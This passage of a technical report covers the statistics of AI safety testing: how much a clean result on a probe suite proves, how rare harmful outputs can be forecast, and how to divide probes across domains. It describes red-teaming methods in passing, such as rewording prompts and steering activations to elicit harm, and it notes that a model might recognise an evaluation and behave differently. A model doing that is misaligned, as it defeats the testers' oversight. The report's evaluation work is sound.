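A release decision often depends on whether a failure rate is acceptable or too high. Kaur's preprint, from July 2026, measures how well a clean result separates an elevated rate, p_u, from an acceptable rate, p_s. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

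The odds of the elevated rate after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. If an evaluator thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, seeing no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.073, so its probability falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, and the probability falls from 50% to 44%.

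To find the number of probes needed for a given shift in belief, the evaluator sets a target τ for the likelihood ratio and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The table gives Kaur's results for three elevated rates, with the acceptable rate always half the elevated one. It also includes a separate standard, *false certification*, the probability that a model with the elevated rate passes every probe.

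| Effect of a clean result | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate halve | 138 probes | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The false-certification row comes from using the rule of three in reverse, since 3 divided by 1% is 300 probes. The other rows also depend on the acceptable rate. If that rate were close to zero instead of 0.5%, a tenfold fall in the odds would take about 230 probes instead of 458, because a nearly perfect model is easier to distinguish from one that fails 1% of the time.

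Kaur derives the target τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

Here L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O₀ is the prior odds of the elevated rate. If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01, and an elevated rate of 1% requires 915 clean probes. If earlier evidence has brought the odds down to 1 to 10, τ is 0.1 and 458 clean probes are enough.

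### When a larger suite can't settle the question

The same formula gives the lowest elevated rate for which a suite of limited size can reach the target. With at most N_max independent probes, and an acceptable rate that is r times the elevated one, this is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N_max × (1 − r))

Kaur sets N_max at 100,000 and r at one half. A perfect result on a suite of that size then halves the odds only if the elevated rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 responses. For rarer failures, even a perfect result on the largest feasible suite would be too weak, so Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. The preprint doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare.

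Kaur presents this boundary as an impossibility theorem, but it depends on assuming that the largest feasible suite has 100,000 probes. That is a reasonable limit for probes written by experts, but a language model can write that many cheaply. If a budget allows a million independent probes, the boundary falls to a tenth. Generated probes still represent only the kinds of request that the generator tends to write.

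Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. One failure in n probes multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The table converts Kaur's results for 520 probes from bits into multipliers of the odds. A multiplier below 1 favours the acceptable rate, and one above 1 favours the elevated rate.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | After no failures | After one failure |
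|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% for 520 probes. The failure is stronger evidence below this *crossing rate*, and the clean result is stronger above it. Kaur uses the strength of clean results above that rate to argue against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

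That argument needs a qualification, which Kaur mentions only briefly. Above twice the crossing rate, or 0.27% here, a single failure also favours the acceptable rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five of the 520 probes on average, so one failure is fewer than expected. In the top row of the table, both results favour the acceptable rate, though a clean result does so more strongly than one failure. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

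### Why a comparison needs more probes than a bound

Bounding a failure rate at 1% takes 299 probes with no failures, far fewer than the 3,679 per model needed to detect that the rate has halved. The bound takes fewer because it only requires that a clean result be unlikely for a model that fails 1% of the time. Such a model would fail three of the 299 probes on average.

In the comparison, both models are likely to fail some probes, so the difference between their failure counts must be large relative to the random variation in both. With 299 probes each, the expected counts are 3 and 1.5, and the better model would fail at least as many probes as the worse one in nearly a third of tests. With 3,679 probes each, the expected counts are about 37 and 18. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error of 7.4, which is enough for 80% power in a one-sided test.

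The figure of 299 probes also assumes that the model passes every one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would do so only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of no failures, its true failure rate would have to be about 0.07%. An evaluator can plan for this by using more probes and allowing a few failures. After one failure, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, so 473 probes with one failure also keep the bound below 1%.

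### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations assume independent probes. Kaur notes that related probes always make a clean result more likely at a given failure rate, because the failures concentrate in fewer families. Suppose a domain has 30 families of ten probes, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and an overall failure rate of 1%. A beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, gives a false-certification probability of about 12%, compared with 5% for independent probes. Reducing it to 5% takes 43 families, or 430 probes. Multiplying the 299 independent probes needed by the design effect gives about 570, but Kaur treats this shortcut as a rough approximation.

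The upper bound needs no assumption about the true failure rate, but the shift in belief depends on which two rates the evaluator compares. With the same 520 clean responses, an evaluator could report that the odds of the higher rate fell fourteenfold by comparing 1% with 0.5%, or by less than a quarter by comparing 0.1% with 0.05%. Kaur acknowledges that published failure rates for leading models are sparse, and recommends registering the target rates before the test.

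The scoring rule determines which failures the bound covers. If a judge detects only 60% of real failures and flags none in 400 responses, the upper bound is 0.75% for the rate of detectable failures but about 1.2% for the rate of all failures. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses raises the measured rate, which could make a rare behaviour measurable with a feasible number of prompts. However, the bound would then apply to a broader behaviour rather than to the most serious harm alone.

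A testing method that provokes failures more reliably can also replace many probes. Suppose, for illustration, that a full campaign by a skilled tester succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed suite would need about 4,400 clean probes for the same effect when the elevated rate is 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour, and Kaur found that hardly any laboratories publish such a result. Even then, the measured rate may overstate how well the campaign works on the model under test if that model recognises the evaluation and behaves differently.

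Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that could benefit if laboratories bought more expert testing. But the mathematics is elementary, as the preprint says, and anyone can use the formulas to check the numbers in the tables above.

### Forecasting failures from probabilities

A model can pass two test prompts even if it would fail one of them once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that a small suite would miss. They call the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour being tested its *elicitation probability*, and use the highest values in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest value in a much larger one.

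The method has four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred or a thousand probes from the same population as the future prompts, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of probes that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

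The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples approach a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for language models but don't prove it.

For example, suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the highest-scoring 1% of probes and 10⁻⁴ for the highest 0.1%. Going from one probe in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to about −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

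In the main test, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four older Claude models would give a specific harmful answer to each prompt. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

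The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4. The average error was about 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 sampled prompts and 2.0 with 100. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler one did so in 72%. A developer can use a forecast this rough as a warning that a harm is likely to appear, but not in place of an upper bound when claiming that the harm is rarer than a stated rate.

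A single fixed answer is also a poor measure of harmful help, because the same information can take many forms. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searching them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points according to the main text and 12 according to the appendix. When no sampled prompt reached 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time.

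A pass-or-fail suite with one response per probe can't support such a forecast, because a clean result contains only zeros and so gives no trend to extrapolate. The evaluator needs either the model's probabilities for a chosen text or many responses to each probe. Collecting 100 responses to each of 1,000 probes means scoring 100,000 responses, and most probabilities well below 1% would still appear as zero. The probes also have to come from the same population as the future prompts, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they don't. Their largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, far short of the billions of prompts that a popular model receives.

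In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of responses needed to estimate the individual probabilities. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on most commercial models.

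In the same study, one harmless response to a prompt can be weak evidence that further responses will be harmless. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using the most likely text. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests had at least one response judged harmful. Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge is fallible. A judge that wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless.

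Rewording a request also changed the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, another small model, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings reached 19%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of such rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which made this an easier test than forecasting for new subjects.

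*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the model's internals. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe responses, generates similar prompts and repeats with a higher severity threshold. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the threshold, the estimated probability of passing three successive thresholds is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 model calls, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

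This method needs a severity score that rises gradually, so that the search can rank passing responses by how close they came to failure. Eshra and colleagues used response length and repetition, which a program can measure exactly. They used a mathematical procedure to choose artificial sequences of words and word fragments as prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur among real users.

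## Ways to divide a fixed budget across domains

A domain with no failures in 50 probes could still have a failure rate as high as 5.8%, and using more probes to lower that bound leaves fewer for the other domains. The best allocation depends on which figure the evaluator wants to report. Suppose a suite has 1,000 probes and four domains, with true failure rates of 20% for medical advice, 5% for legal advice, 1% for self-harm and 0.1% for weapons. Each domain counts for a quarter of the overall rate. These rates are invented, and a real evaluator wouldn't know them in advance, but they allow an exact comparison of allocation rules. The calculations assume independent probes with one response each.

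### The smallest error for the overall rate

The overall rate is a weighted average of the domain rates. If domain j has weight W_j, n_j probes and a within-domain standard deviation σ_j, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all domains of

W_j²σ_j²/n_j

For pass-or-fail scores, σ_j is √(p_j(1 − p_j)). *Proportional allocation* gives each domain a share of the probes equal to its weight. Here, each domain gets 250 probes, and the standard error is 0.74 percentage points. Drawing 1,000 probes at random from the four domains pooled together would raise the standard error to 0.78 points, because the number from each domain would vary by chance.

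Neyman (1934) showed that proportional allocation isn't the best choice when some groups vary more than others. A short derivation appears in Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a study of how to audit a model's answers with few human labels. Suppose the evaluator wants to minimise a sum of terms a_j/n_j with a fixed total of N probes. One more probe in domain j reduces the sum by about a_j/n_j². At the best split this reduction is the same in every domain, since otherwise moving a probe would help, so n_j must be proportional to √a_j. For the overall rate, a_j is W_j²σ_j², which gives *Neyman allocation*:

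n_j = N × W_jσ_j / (sum of W_kσ_k over all domains)

Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, trace the rule back further, to a 1923 paper by Tschuprow.

In the example, the standard deviations are 0.400 for medical advice, 0.218 for legal advice, 0.099 for self-harm and 0.032 for weapons, so Neyman allocation gives these domains 534, 291, 133 and 42 probes respectively. This lowers the standard error of the overall rate from 0.74 percentage points under equal division to 0.59. Equal division would need about 1,560 probes to reach the same standard error. With 250 probes already in each domain, one more medical probe reduces the variance 160 times as much as one more weapons probe.

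An evaluator can also build the split one probe at a time. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that always adding the next probe to the domain with the largest W_j²σ_j²/(n_j(n_j + 1)) gives the best whole-number split at every budget. The United States uses the same procedure, called the Huntington–Hill method, to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

The rule reduces the overall error but barely tests the weapons domain. With 42 probes, that domain would show no failures 96% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would then be 6.9%, against a true rate of 0.1%. The rule is working as intended, because a domain that almost never fails contributes little to the error of an average, and an evaluator who cares only about the average has little reason to test it.

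The gain over proportional allocation also depends on how much the σ_j differ across domains. The reduction in variance equals the variance of the σ_j divided by N. If the four failure rates were 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%, Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by only about 0.5%.

### When the evaluator doesn't know the rates

Neyman allocation requires an estimate of each domain's standard deviation before the test, and bad estimates can make the result less precise than equal division would. If the evaluator in the example had the order of the standard deviations backwards and gave 42 probes to medical advice and 534 to weapons, the standard error would be 1.62 points, more than twice that of equal division. Neyman warned of this risk and advised proportional allocation when investigators can't tell in advance what they will measure.

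When a suite scores several behaviours on the same probes, each behaviour has its own best split. Neyman described a survey of Polish workers that measured many characteristics, including age, marriage and number of children. Their standard deviations all rose with the number of workers in a district, so one adjusted split worked for all of them. If the standard deviations of the behaviours don't rise and fall together across domains, proportional allocation is again the safe choice.

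Choi and colleagues give another reason to prefer dividing probes in proportion to the domain weights. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error whatever the failure rates are, and the bound is tightest with this split. With 250 probes per domain, it guarantees that the estimate is within 4.3 points of the true overall rate at least 95% of the time. With the Neyman split, the bound widens to 6.5 points, even though the actual standard error is smaller.

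All of these rules assume that the evaluator draws probes at random within each domain. In his paper, Neyman mainly argued for random sampling over purposive selection, which picks groups whose averages match known figures for the whole population. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had purposively selected 29 of Italy's 214 districts to estimate the country's rate of population growth, and judged the results unsatisfactory. Hand-picking probes has the same weakness, and no allocation formula accounts for the error this introduces.

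### Probes that cost different amounts

A weapons probe may need one specialist to write it and another to score the response, while a program can check a legal citation. When costs differ like this, the evaluator should compare reductions in variance per unit of money rather than per probe. If a probe in domain j costs c_j, the best n_j is proportional to W_jσ_j/√c_j, as Morikawa and colleagues note. Quadrupling the cost of each probe in a domain therefore halves its number of probes relative to the other domains.

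Suppose the budget is 1,000 units, each weapons probe costs nine units and every other probe costs one. The best split for estimating the overall rate is then about 492, 268, 122 and 13 probes. Weapons falls from 42 probes to 13, although those 13 use nearly 12% of the budget. Harms that require specialist knowledge are often both rare and expensive to test, and a rule that minimises the overall error gives them fewer probes for both reasons.

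An evaluator who wants a given precision in the weapons domain can't save money this way, because a higher price per probe doesn't change how many probes that precision takes. Equal division at these prices would give 83 probes per domain instead of 250.

### The same precision in every domain

When a report gives a separate rate for each domain, the weights no longer matter. An evaluator who knows nothing about the rates has to allow for the worst case, a rate of 50%, where the standard error is 0.5/√n_j for a domain with n_j probes. Dividing the probes equally makes the largest of these worst-case errors as small as possible, so it is the *minimax* choice. With 250 probes in each domain, no standard error can exceed 3.2 percentage points, and the upper bound on the rate is 1.2% in any domain where the behaviour never appears.

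If the evaluator has good estimates of the rates, minimax allocation makes the standard errors equal by setting n_j in proportion to p_j(1 − p_j). In the example, this gives 733, 217, 45 and 5 probes, with an error of about 1.5 points in each domain. Equal absolute errors make little sense when failure rates differ by a factor of 200. An estimate of 20% give or take 1.5 points is useful for medical advice, but 1.5 points is fifteen times the true rate for weapons.

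The alternative is to equalise the *relative standard error*, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself:

√((1 − p_j)/(p_j n_j))

The relative standard error is the same in every domain when n_j, the number of prompts in domain j, is proportional to (1 − p_j)/p_j, where p_j is the rate of the behaviour in that domain. In the example, these ratios are 4, 19, 99 and 999, so the domains get 4, 17, 88 and 891 of the 1,000 prompts. The table compares the four divisions.

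| Rule | Medical (20%) | Legal (5%) | Self-harm (1%) | Weapons (0.1%) | Standard error of overall rate | Chance that weapons comes out clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.74 points | 78% |
| Neyman | 534 | 291 | 133 | 42 | 0.59 points | 96% |
| Equal absolute error | 733 | 217 | 45 | 5 | 0.73 points | over 99% |
| Equal relative error | 4 | 17 | 88 | 891 | 5.2 points | 41% |

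With this budget, equalising relative precision across domains leaves every estimate imprecise. The relative standard error is 106%, so each estimate is typically off by about as much as the failure rate itself. The expected number of failures is below one in every domain, and each domain, including medical advice with its 20% failure rate, has about a 41% chance of showing no failures.

The evaluator can set a limit on the relative error in each domain and work out the smallest suite that meets all the limits. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, do this for business surveys, with a further limit on the error of the overall average. A limit of 50% in each domain requires 16, 76, 396 and 3,996 probes, or 4,484 in all, and weapons accounts for 89% of them. Adding a limit of 10% on the overall rate raises the total only to about 4,970.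 The extra probes all go to medical and legal advice, where they reduce the overall error fastest.

Calculating these totals again requires knowing the failure rates in advance. An evaluator can avoid guessing them by running each domain until it reaches a fixed number of failures, because the relative error depends mainly on that number. Stopping at four failures takes about 20, 80, 400 and 4,000 probes on average. If the kth failure comes on probe n, the unbiased estimate of the failure rate is (k − 1)/(n − 1), because stopping on a failure makes k/n slightly too high on average. The method also needs a cap on the number of probes, since a domain with no failures would otherwise never finish.

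### Many domains or many probes in each

The rules so far take the list of domains as given, but an evaluator designing a general suite also has to choose how many domains to include. Cohen, in *Sample Size Considerations for Multilevel Surveys*, discusses the same choice for household surveys, which can sample a few households in each of many neighbourhoods or many households in each of a few.

Suppose the evaluator draws D domains at random from a much larger range of subjects and runs n probes in each. The true domain rates vary with variance τ², and scores within a domain have an average variance of σ². The variance of the overall rate is

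τ²/D + σ²/(Dn)

Extra probes in the same domains shrink only the second term. Extra domains shrink both, but each new domain needs its own definition, scoring rule and perhaps its own expert. If a domain costs c_D to set up and each probe costs c_P, the total cost is D(c_D + c_P n). Multiplying the variance by the cost removes D:

(τ² + σ²/n)(c_D + c_P n)

Whatever the budget, the best n is the one that makes this product smallest. Two of its terms depend on n: τ²c_P n, which rises with n, and σ²c_D/n, which falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

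n = √((c_D/c_P) × (σ²/τ²))

For example, suppose the average failure rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between domains. Then τ² is 0.0025, and σ² is 0.09 − 0.0025, or 0.0875, which is 35 times τ². If setting up a domain costs as much as running 20 probes, the best depth is √(20 × 35), or about 26 probes per domain. The table shows five ways to spend a budget worth 1,000 probes.

| Domains | Probes per domain | Total probes | Standard error of overall rate |
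|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 900 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 1.6 points |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 1.7 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 points |

The design with the most probes has the largest error. With five domains, the error can't fall below 2.2 points however many probes each domain gets, because a different five domains would have given a different average. The error changes little between 20 and 25 domains, so rough guesses for the costs and variances are good enough. If domains differ more, the best suite has more domains and fewer probes in each. With a standard deviation of 10 points between domains, the best number falls to about 13 probes per domain. If a new domain costs nothing beyond its probes, the best design under the formula is as many domains as possible with one probe in each.

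To estimate τ² from an earlier suite, the evaluator has to subtract σ²/n from the variance of the observed rates, which removes the contribution of sampling error on average. With 30 probes per domain, the observed rates in this example would have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, although the true rates have a standard deviation of only 5. An evaluator who skips the subtraction will overestimate the differences between domains and use too few probes in each.

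The formula also gives the best number of responses per probe, with probes in place of domains and responses in place of probes. In the earlier case of 100 measles probes, the model failed half the time on 20 probes and never on the other 80, so the variance between probes is 0.04 and the average variance within them is 0.05. If writing a probe costs as much as running and scoring 100 responses, the best number of responses per probe is √(100 × 0.05/0.04), or about 11. If writing a probe costs no more than a single response, one response per probe is best.

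#### A fixed list of domains

Most suites report on a list of domains fixed by a policy or law, and the evaluator doesn't want to generalise beyond it. If the suite covers the whole list, τ² drops out of the variance and only σ²/(Dn) remains. The precision of an equally weighted overall rate then depends on the total number of probes, Dn, however different the domains are. This is why the overall standard error earlier in the report was the same whether the 1,000 probes were divided among 1, 10, 50 or 200 domains.

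If the budget can't cover every domain on the list, the evaluator can draw some of them at random. With L domains on the list, the first term becomes (τ²/D) × (1 − D/L). Covering 20 of 40 domains with 30 probes each gives a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for an unlimited range of domains. The best depth is still about 26 probes per domain until the suite covers the whole list, and any remaining budget should then go to more probes per domain. For a list of 12 domains, the same budget covers all 12 with 63 probes each and gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

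None of this helps when an evaluator leaves out domains because they are awkward or expensive to test. The omission biases the result by an unknown amount, and running more probes in the remaining domains doesn't reduce that bias. A regulator who requires a finding on each domain needs enough probes in each, and the breadth formula doesn't determine how many that is.

### Screening first and then going deeper

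A general suite and a domain-specific suite can form two stages of one evaluation. The evaluator first runs a few probes in every domain, then spends the rest of the budget on the domains where the model failed. The table shows how often a domain would pass the first stage with no failures.

| True failure rate | 40 screening probes | 100 screening probes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 1% |
| 2% | 45% | 13% |
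| 1% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% |

A screen of 40 probes misses a 2% failure rate almost half the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 149 probes per domain. In the four-domain example, screening each domain with 40 would use 160 of the 1,000 probes. The screen would almost always flag medical advice, and it would flag legal advice 87% of the time, self-harm 33% and weapons 4%. The other 840 probes would usually go to medical and legal advice, where the failures were easiest to see.

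Screening suits an evaluator who wants to measure common failures well and can tolerate missing rare ones. The evaluator should send any domain where even a 0.1% failure rate would matter straight to the second stage and screen only the others.

#### Why flagged domains need fresh probes

If an evaluator selects a domain because of its screening result, that result is a biased estimate of the domain's failure rate. With 40 probes per domain and a flag for any failure, a flagged domain always has an observed failure rate of at least 2.5%. A domain with a true rate of 2% has an average observed rate of 3.6% in the tests that flag it, and zero in the rest. The weapons domain has a true rate of 0.1%, so its observed rate is at least 25 times too high whenever it is flagged.

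New probes remove the bias because they played no part in the selection. Suppose a flagged domain has a true rate of 2% and the evaluator follows up with 210 new probes. The new probes alone give 2.0% on average, while pooling them with the original 40 gives 2.3%. Leaving out the original 40 raises the standard error by about 9%. Pooling would do little harm here because the bias is small compared with the standard error of about 1 point. With only 40 new probes, the pooled estimate would average 2.8%.

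Choi and colleagues describe a way to keep the first-stage results when the probes come from a fixed bank. They treat the results already observed as known and use the second stage to estimate only the remainder. If a domain has a bank of 500 probes, and the model fails 3 of the 40 it has already answered and 2 of 100 drawn at random from the other 460, the estimate is

(3 + 460 × 2/100)/500 = 2.4%

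Simply pooling the results would give 5 out of 140, or 3.6%. When the bank is very large, the 40 screening probes have almost no weight in this formula, and the estimate is practically the same as one from fresh probes alone. The method is unbiased only if every domain gets some second-stage probes, so a rule that drops all the clean domains makes it biased.

#### Using the first stage to set the split

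The first stage can also supply the standard deviations for Neyman allocation. However, if each σ_j is computed directly from the pilot results, a domain with no failures in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero and receives no further probes. With ten pilot probes, this would happen to the legal domain 60% of the time. In simulations by Morikawa and colleagues with similar failure rates, this method produced up to 38 times the mean squared error of the ideal split.

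Choi and colleagues guard against this by adding half a failure to each pilot count and one to the number of probes. A pilot of ten probes with no failures then gives a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and a standard deviation of 0.21. If the pilot in the example produced two medical failures and none elsewhere, medical advice would have about 395 probes after the second stage and each of the other domains about 202. The second-stage probes alone would give a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points for the overall rate, which is between the standard errors from equal division and the ideal Neyman split. The weapons domain gets nearly five times its ideal Neyman number only because ten probes are too few to measure how rare its failures are.

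Morikawa and colleagues update the split as results arrive. Before each probe, their method draws a plausible variance for each domain from a probability distribution based on the results so far. It then picks the domain where one more probe would reduce the overall variance most if the drawn values were true. A domain with few probes has a wide distribution, so the method sometimes draws a high variance for it and probes it again. They prove that the shares approach the Neyman split as the number of probes grows. In the long run, the weapons domain would therefore again get few probes, but by then there would be good evidence that its failures are rare.

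### Minimums and other compromises

Reporting both an overall rate and a rate for each domain requires a compromise, and the simplest is a minimum number of probes per domain. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum because a method that optimises a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety. The evaluator can derive the minimum from the upper bound on the failure rate needed when a domain shows no failures. A bound of 2% requires about 150 probes.

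If the example sets a minimum of 150 probes per domain, self-harm and weapons get 150 each. The other 700 are split between medical and legal advice in the Neyman proportions, 453 and 247. The standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.59 to 0.62 points, while the bound after a clean weapons result falls from 6.9% to 2.0%. Small departures from the best split barely reduce the precision of the overall rate, so a minimum is usually practical unless the suite has many domains. With 50 domains, the same minimum would require 7,500 probes.

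When the domains have very different weights, the evaluator may want something between proportional and equal division. Suppose the four domains account for 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of real use. Proportional allocation would give weapons just 10 of the 1,000 probes. Keto and Pahkinen describe a mixture of the two splits, which in equal parts gives 475, 225, 170 and 130. Another option is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1 and divide the probes in proportion to the result. A power of one half gives 497, 266, 178 and 59. According to Molefe (2022), a well-chosen power comes close to the best possible compromise between the overall and separate estimates.

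Bankier's *power allocation*, from 1988, also takes account of relative error. It gives each domain a number of probes proportional to X_j^q × √((1 − p_j)/p_j), where X_j measures the domain's size or importance and q is a constant the evaluator chooses. If X_j is the domain's expected contribution to all failures, W_jp_j, then q = 1 gives Neyman allocation. At q = 0 the contribution has no effect, and the split in the example is 42, 91, 208 and 659. At q = 0.5 it is 231, 252, 258 and 259. Equal division is therefore close to a midpoint between minimising error in the overall rate and limiting relative error in each domain, which is a better argument for it than simplicity.

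#### Weights for severity

Under all of these rules, a bad legal citation counts as much as help with a weapon. If the evaluator can say how much worse one failure is than another, the natural quantity to estimate is the expected harm per response, the sum of W_js_jp_j, where s_j is the severity of a failure in domain j. The best n_j is then proportional to W_js_jσ_j. With severities of 1 for medical and legal failures, 10 for self-harm and 100 for weapons, the split is 84 medical prompts, 46 legal, 208 self-harm and 662 weapons.

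That result depends heavily on the severity weights, which nobody can measure. If a weapons failure has a weight of 10 instead of 100, the weapons domain gets 164 probes instead of 662. An evaluator who uses severity weights should fix them before the test, publish them, and check how much the split changes under other reasonable values. Also setting a minimum number of probes per domain protects against a weight that turns out to be far too low.

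Evaluators can also weight the estimates themselves. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe a method by Longford that minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors of the domain estimates and the overall estimate. With equal weights and separate estimates for each domain, this method reproduces the Neyman split exactly, so it gives small domains no extra protection. The errors are still in percentage points, so a domain with a rate of 0.1% still looks easy to measure. To give that domain more probes, evaluators have to assign it a higher priority, use a relative measure of error or set a minimum number of probes.

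#### Splits that rely on partial pooling

With *partial pooling*, the evaluator estimates each domain partly from its own data and partly from the other domains. This makes small samples more useful, and Molefe notes that the best split can then leave the smallest domains with no sample. Keto and Pahkinen give an example with 9,815 Finnish flats for sale in 14 districts. Their method used flat sizes to help predict prices, and gave no sample to the two smallest districts. The estimates for those two were still fairly accurate because their averages were close to those of the whole population. Helsinki, where the average price was more than three times the overall average, had one of the largest errors.

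In a safety suite, the domain that differs most from the others is often the one the evaluator most needs to find. If no probes come from that domain, partial pooling will estimate its rate as close to the average, whatever the true rate is. Even an evaluator who plans to pool should set a minimum number of probes for each domain.

### Finding at least one failure

An evaluator who only wants to discover a failure needs a different criterion, such as the probability of finding at least one. Software engineers usually use this criterion to compare *partition testing*, which divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tests each group, with random testing, which draws from all inputs together.

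With random testing, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the overall failure rate. With partition testing, it is one minus the product of (1 − p_j)^n_j over all groups. The table shows both probabilities for the four domains with a budget of 20 probes.

| Division of 20 probes | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all four domains | 74% |
| Five in each domain | 76% |
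| All in medical advice | 99% |
| All in weapons | 2% |

Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. Chen and Yu proved in 1994 that it is never worse if the probes are allocated in proportion to group size. A weighted geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so proportional allocation never raises the probability of missing every failure. The advantage is often small, as it is here.

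When the evaluator doesn't know which domain contains the fault, dividing the prompts equally is the best protection. Suppose the model fails 2% of the time in one unknown domain out of four and never in the others. Testing five prompts in each domain gives a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. Testing all 20 in one domain chosen at random gives an 8.3% chance on average, and no chance if the chosen domain is the wrong one.

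These results don't apply to a suite that reports on every domain. In the example, putting every probe into medical advice is the best way to find a single failure, but it leaves the other three domains untested. A failure in medical advice also provides no evidence about weapons, where finding at least one failure with 95% probability would take 2,995 probes, about three times the whole budget.

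## How uneven coverage makes a domain look safe

A suite that puts most of its probes in a few domains can make the neglected ones look safe. A domain with few probes may show no failures by chance. A safe domain with many probes can outweigh a dangerous one with few in the overall failure rate. A domain without probes may not appear in the report, and a domain with hundreds of similar probes can miss a type of failure. The first problem is *random error*, which shrinks as a domain gets more probes. The others cause *bias*, an error that goes in the same direction every time and remains however many similar probes the evaluator adds.

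### Small domains at both ends of a ranking

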